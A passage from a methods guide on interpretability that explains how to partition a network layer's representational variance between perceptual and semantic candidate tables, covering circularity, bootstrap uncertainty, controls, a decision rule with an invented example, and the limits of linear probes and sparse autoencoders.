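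Suppose a layer tracks only appearance and correlates at 0.60 with the perceptual table P, which captures only some of the relevant visual properties. The researcher takes the language-derived table S from a sibling model trained on much the same data. S correlates at 0.85 with the layer and at 0.55 with P. The partition then attributes 39% of the layer's variance to S alone, 3% to P alone, and 33% to both. The layer looks semantic because the sibling model has learnt the same visual properties, including those missing from P.

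Large language models evidently share a great deal of structure. Schiekiera and colleagues compared the similarities between words in each of eight language models, most of them from different developers, with the average similarities in the other seven. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.20 for fastText and 0.11 for BERT. A high correlation between two large language models therefore does not show what their shared structure represents, even if the models come from different companies.

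Circularity can also enter in less obvious ways:

- The system under test, or an earlier version of it, wrote the captions.
- The text-embedding model started from the same base model as the system. This would be the case if someone used Qwen3 Embedding to analyse Qwen3.
- The "image-only network" is the image encoder of the vision-language model under test, which makes the perceptual candidate circular instead.
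- The researcher chose the candidate's layer because it matched the system best.

No text model is entirely independent, because nearly all of them learn from overlapping collections of web pages. FastText is a reasonable choice because its simple design limits what it can share with a large model. Tables of dictionary categories or human word associations are more independent still. All of these may miss subtler aspects of meaning, so they tend to underestimate how semantic a layer is.

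A related model can still provide a severe test of the perceptual candidate, P. If P has a unique part even when S comes from a related model, the layer carries perceptual structure that the related model lacks. The result is uninformative if P has no unique part, as nearly happened in the example.

### The partition and its uncertainty

The researcher now fits each layer's dissimilarity matrix on P, on S and on both, and calculates the unique and shared parts from the three scores. Allowing only weights of 0 or more is sensible, as this would remove the background table's spurious unique part in the earlier example of a network that ignores backgrounds. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) partitioned brain data using a regression with this restriction, but warns that suppression may still have inflated its unique parts. With two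 candidates, suppression can still inflate the unique parts if the candidates correlate negatively.

A second analysis should predict the activations themselves from the features in P and S, with a separate penalty for each set. If the two analyses disagree, it is probably because a candidate contains the right features but weights them differently from the layer.

Both analyses need to be tested on inputs that were not used for fitting. For an analysis of pairs, Schiekiera and colleagues split their 5,000 nouns into 4,000 for fitting and 1,000 for testing, and formed pairs only within each group. The 1,000 test words still gave 499,500 pairs. Before computing similarities, they also subtracted each unit's mean over the fitting words only, so that no information about the test words entered the fit.

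To estimate uncertainty, the researcher resamples the inputs and recalculates every partition. *MAS-BIT* (2026), which describes a system that turns brain recordings into text, did this 2,000 times for its similarity analyses and used the same random draws for all the models and reference tables. If all layers share the same draws, the interval for the difference between two layers' scores is usually narrower than their separate intervals suggest, because an unusual input affects both scores in the same draw.

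Neighbouring inputs from a continuous text, such as successive sentences of a story, are not independent, so a significance test should shuffle whole blocks. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) shuffled blocks of brain responses 1,000 times and recalculated the partition after each shuffle.

The last step is to run the analysis unchanged on the second set of inputs. Because both sets came from one pool, agreement between them shows only that the result holds for inputs of that type. A set from another source, such as casual photographs instead of studio ones, would test whether the result holds for other types of input.

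### Controls

P will often have a unique part even in an untrained copy of the network, so the researcher can attribute only the increase in the trained layer to training. A unique part for S in the untrained copy is more worrying. Random weights contain no knowledge of meaning, so S must be capturing visual properties or word forms that P omits.

If the developers have released the model's starting weights, these are a better baseline than a fresh random draw. Papadimitriou and Prince followed the embeddings of two language models throughout training. Among the thousand most frequent words, only the top hundred had entirely lost the similarities that came from their random starting values. Most of the rarer words kept a trace of those similarities, which a new random copy would not contain.

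Text inputs also need tables for word properties that are neither perceptual nor semantic in the intended sense. One table should record how many letters or tokens two words share, and another how far apart they are in frequency. In the same study, the match with meaning levelled off early in training, while the match with frequency kept rising until the end when the researchers ranked the words by frequency. The match with frequency went up and down when they used raw counts, which differ by billions between the most common words and other common words.

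Length is also a concern for captions and sentences. *MAS-BIT* removed differences in length from both tables before correlating them, and also compared only sentences with the same number of words. A table of concreteness is also worth adding, because *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* attributes part of the match between people and models to it. All these tables can enter the regression as a third block, so that P and S are credited only with what the block cannot explain.

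The candidate feature sets should also have the same number of dimensions in at least one version of the analysis. When Shen and colleagues cut the fastText embeddings from 100 dimensions to 25, the size of their acoustic set, the embeddings' unique contribution fell to 57% of its original value on average. With 10 dimensions, it fell to 29%. They conclude that a substantial part of the embeddings' contribution reflects the number of dimensions rather than lexical content alone. However, cutting dimensions also removes information about the words. In another check, with the acoustic, phonetic and speaker features, they shuffled a set across the inputs instead of removing it, which made the features useless but kept their number the same. The results hardly changed, so additional features do not seem to raise the score unless they carry information. Both versions of the analysis are worth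 reporting, because equal sizes show how much each candidate explains per dimension and full sizes show how much it explains in total.

In an analysis of dissimilarity matrices, the number of tables matters more than the number of features, because each table has one weight. Comparing four perceptual tables with one table of captions would give the perceptual features more freedom to fit, with four weights instead of one.

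### A decision rule

For this rule, a unique part can count as large enough to matter if it meets three requirements. The lower end of its 95% bootstrap interval is above 5% of the layer's variance. The part stays above 5% with the control tables in the regression and with each alternative version of the rival candidate. The same holds on the second set of inputs. The 5% threshold is a convention, and a researcher with a reason to use another value can choose it in advance.

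The possible outcomes are:

- Mainly perceptual: P's unique part meets the requirements and is more than twice as large as S's in at least 95% of the bootstrap draws.
- Mainly semantic: S's unique part meets the requirements and is more than twice as large as P's in at least 95% of the draws. This also holds when S comes from text that does not describe appearance.
- Both: the two unique parts meet the requirements, and neither is reliably more than twice as large as the other.
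- Undetermined: everything else.

"Mainly semantic" needs the additional condition because S is only a stand-in for meaning. If captions have a large unique part but a table of categories and uses has none, the layer may track visible details that are in the captions but not in P. The rule then gives "undetermined".

In this invented example, a researcher has chosen photographs for which P and S correlate at 0.40 and has calculated each table's correlation with an early, a middle and a late layer of a vision-language model. The bootstrap intervals are narrow, and all the controls give reassuring results. The partition gives the following values, with the parts as percentages of the layer's variance.

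| Layer | Correlation with P | Correlation with S | Unique P | Unique S | Shared | Unexplained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.30 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 64 | Mainly perceptual |
| Middle | 0.55 | 0.55 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 57 | Both |
| Late | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0 | 33 | 9 | 58 | Mainly semantic |

The early layer's correlation of 0.30 with S is weak evidence that the layer represents meaning. Most of the correlation follows from the overlap between P and S, and the excess explains less than half a percent of the variance. The same applies to the late layer's correlation with P.

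The classification of the middle layer depends on the choice of inputs. If the researcher had used ordinary photographs, for which P and S correlate at 0.80, and the layer had still correlated at 0.55 with each, each unique part would have been 3% and the shared part 27%. The outcome would have been "undetermined", even though the layer's correlations with P and S were unchanged. Even with the better photographs, "both" applies only to the layer as a whole. Some units may respond to appearance and others to category, or every unit may respond to a mixture.

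### What the unexplained variance means

More than half of the variance in each invented layer is unexplained. Unlike in a brain recording, noise cannot account for any of it, so it consists of real differences between inputs that neither candidate predicts. Calling the early layer "mainly perceptual" therefore means that perceptual features account for most of the 36% of its variance that the two candidates explain. The label should always appear with that figure. If both candidates explain less than about 10% of a layer's variance, the main finding is that the layer does something else.

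Several networks may share the missing structure. On its own, fastText explained only about 4% of the variance in the language models that Schiekiera and colleagues studied. A regression on fastText, BERT and the average of the other language models explained 57% on new words. Much of what fastText missed was therefore structure that large language models have in common, though the average does not identify what that structure is.

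To identify a feature that P and S miss, the researcher can list the pairs of inputs for which the prediction is furthest from the real distance. If a candle and a torch are much closer together in the layer than P and S predict, and so are a lighthouse and a street lamp, the researcher could add a table of things that give light. The new table needs to be tested on other inputs, because the researcher found it by looking at the errors on these.

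### What linear probes and sparse autoencoders would answer

A linear probe reverses the regressions above by predicting a property of the input, such as its colour or category, from a weighted sum of the activations. It shows whether the property can be read from the layer, but not how much of the layer's variance the property accounts for.

How well a probe can read a feature from the activations can differ considerably from how much that feature helps predict them. In wav2vec2, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet when Shen and colleagues predicted the activations from the features, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker did. In a version they fine-tuned to recognise speakers, speaker identity accounted for almost everything the features could explain in the top layers, and removing the acoustic or phonetic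 features made hardly any difference. A probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers better than chance.

A probe might also recover an object's colour from the invented late layer, even though P has no unique part there. The probe is the better tool for questions about privacy or bias, such as whether a model retains a person's skin tone, because even a small amount of readable information may matter. But a high probe score can be misleading about which features organise the layer.

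Probes also have trouble with correlated features. A probe that recovers the category "fruit" may be relying on roundness and bright colours. Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares a probe given the activations and a control variable with one given only the control variable. If the control is the visible features, the comparison would show whether the activations add any information about category. This is the nearest equivalent of a unique part, but it measures improvement in predicting the category, so the scores for colour and category are still not on a common scale.

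A sparse autoencoder can be used without choosing candidate features in advance. It is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate each feature and gives it a label, such as "yellow things" or "kitchen tools". Like the labelling of VGG-16's dimensions, this can reveal features missing from P and S, but when the inputs share both appearance and meaning, the label depends on the researcher's judgement.

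The share of features with a given label can differ from the share of variance they explain. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) sorted the features of a layer of GPT-2 XL into semantic, syntactic and lexical ones and used them to predict brain activity. Semantic features made up 41% of the total and uniquely explained 52% of the variance that all the features explained, while lexical features made up 11% and uniquely explained none. Of the features labelled semantic, 11% were mislabelled, and reclassifying them made the predictions slightly less accurate.

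That study's target was the brain, so its percentages do not classify GPT-2 XL itself, but one of its controls would be useful for doing so. The researchers compared the semantic features with randomly chosen ones whose activations had the same total variance. The random features predicted brain activity with a correlation of 0.213, which was 0.072 lower than that of the semantic features. In a test of an AI system, the same control could show whether removing the features labelled "semantic" changes the model's answers about category more than removing random features with the same total variance.
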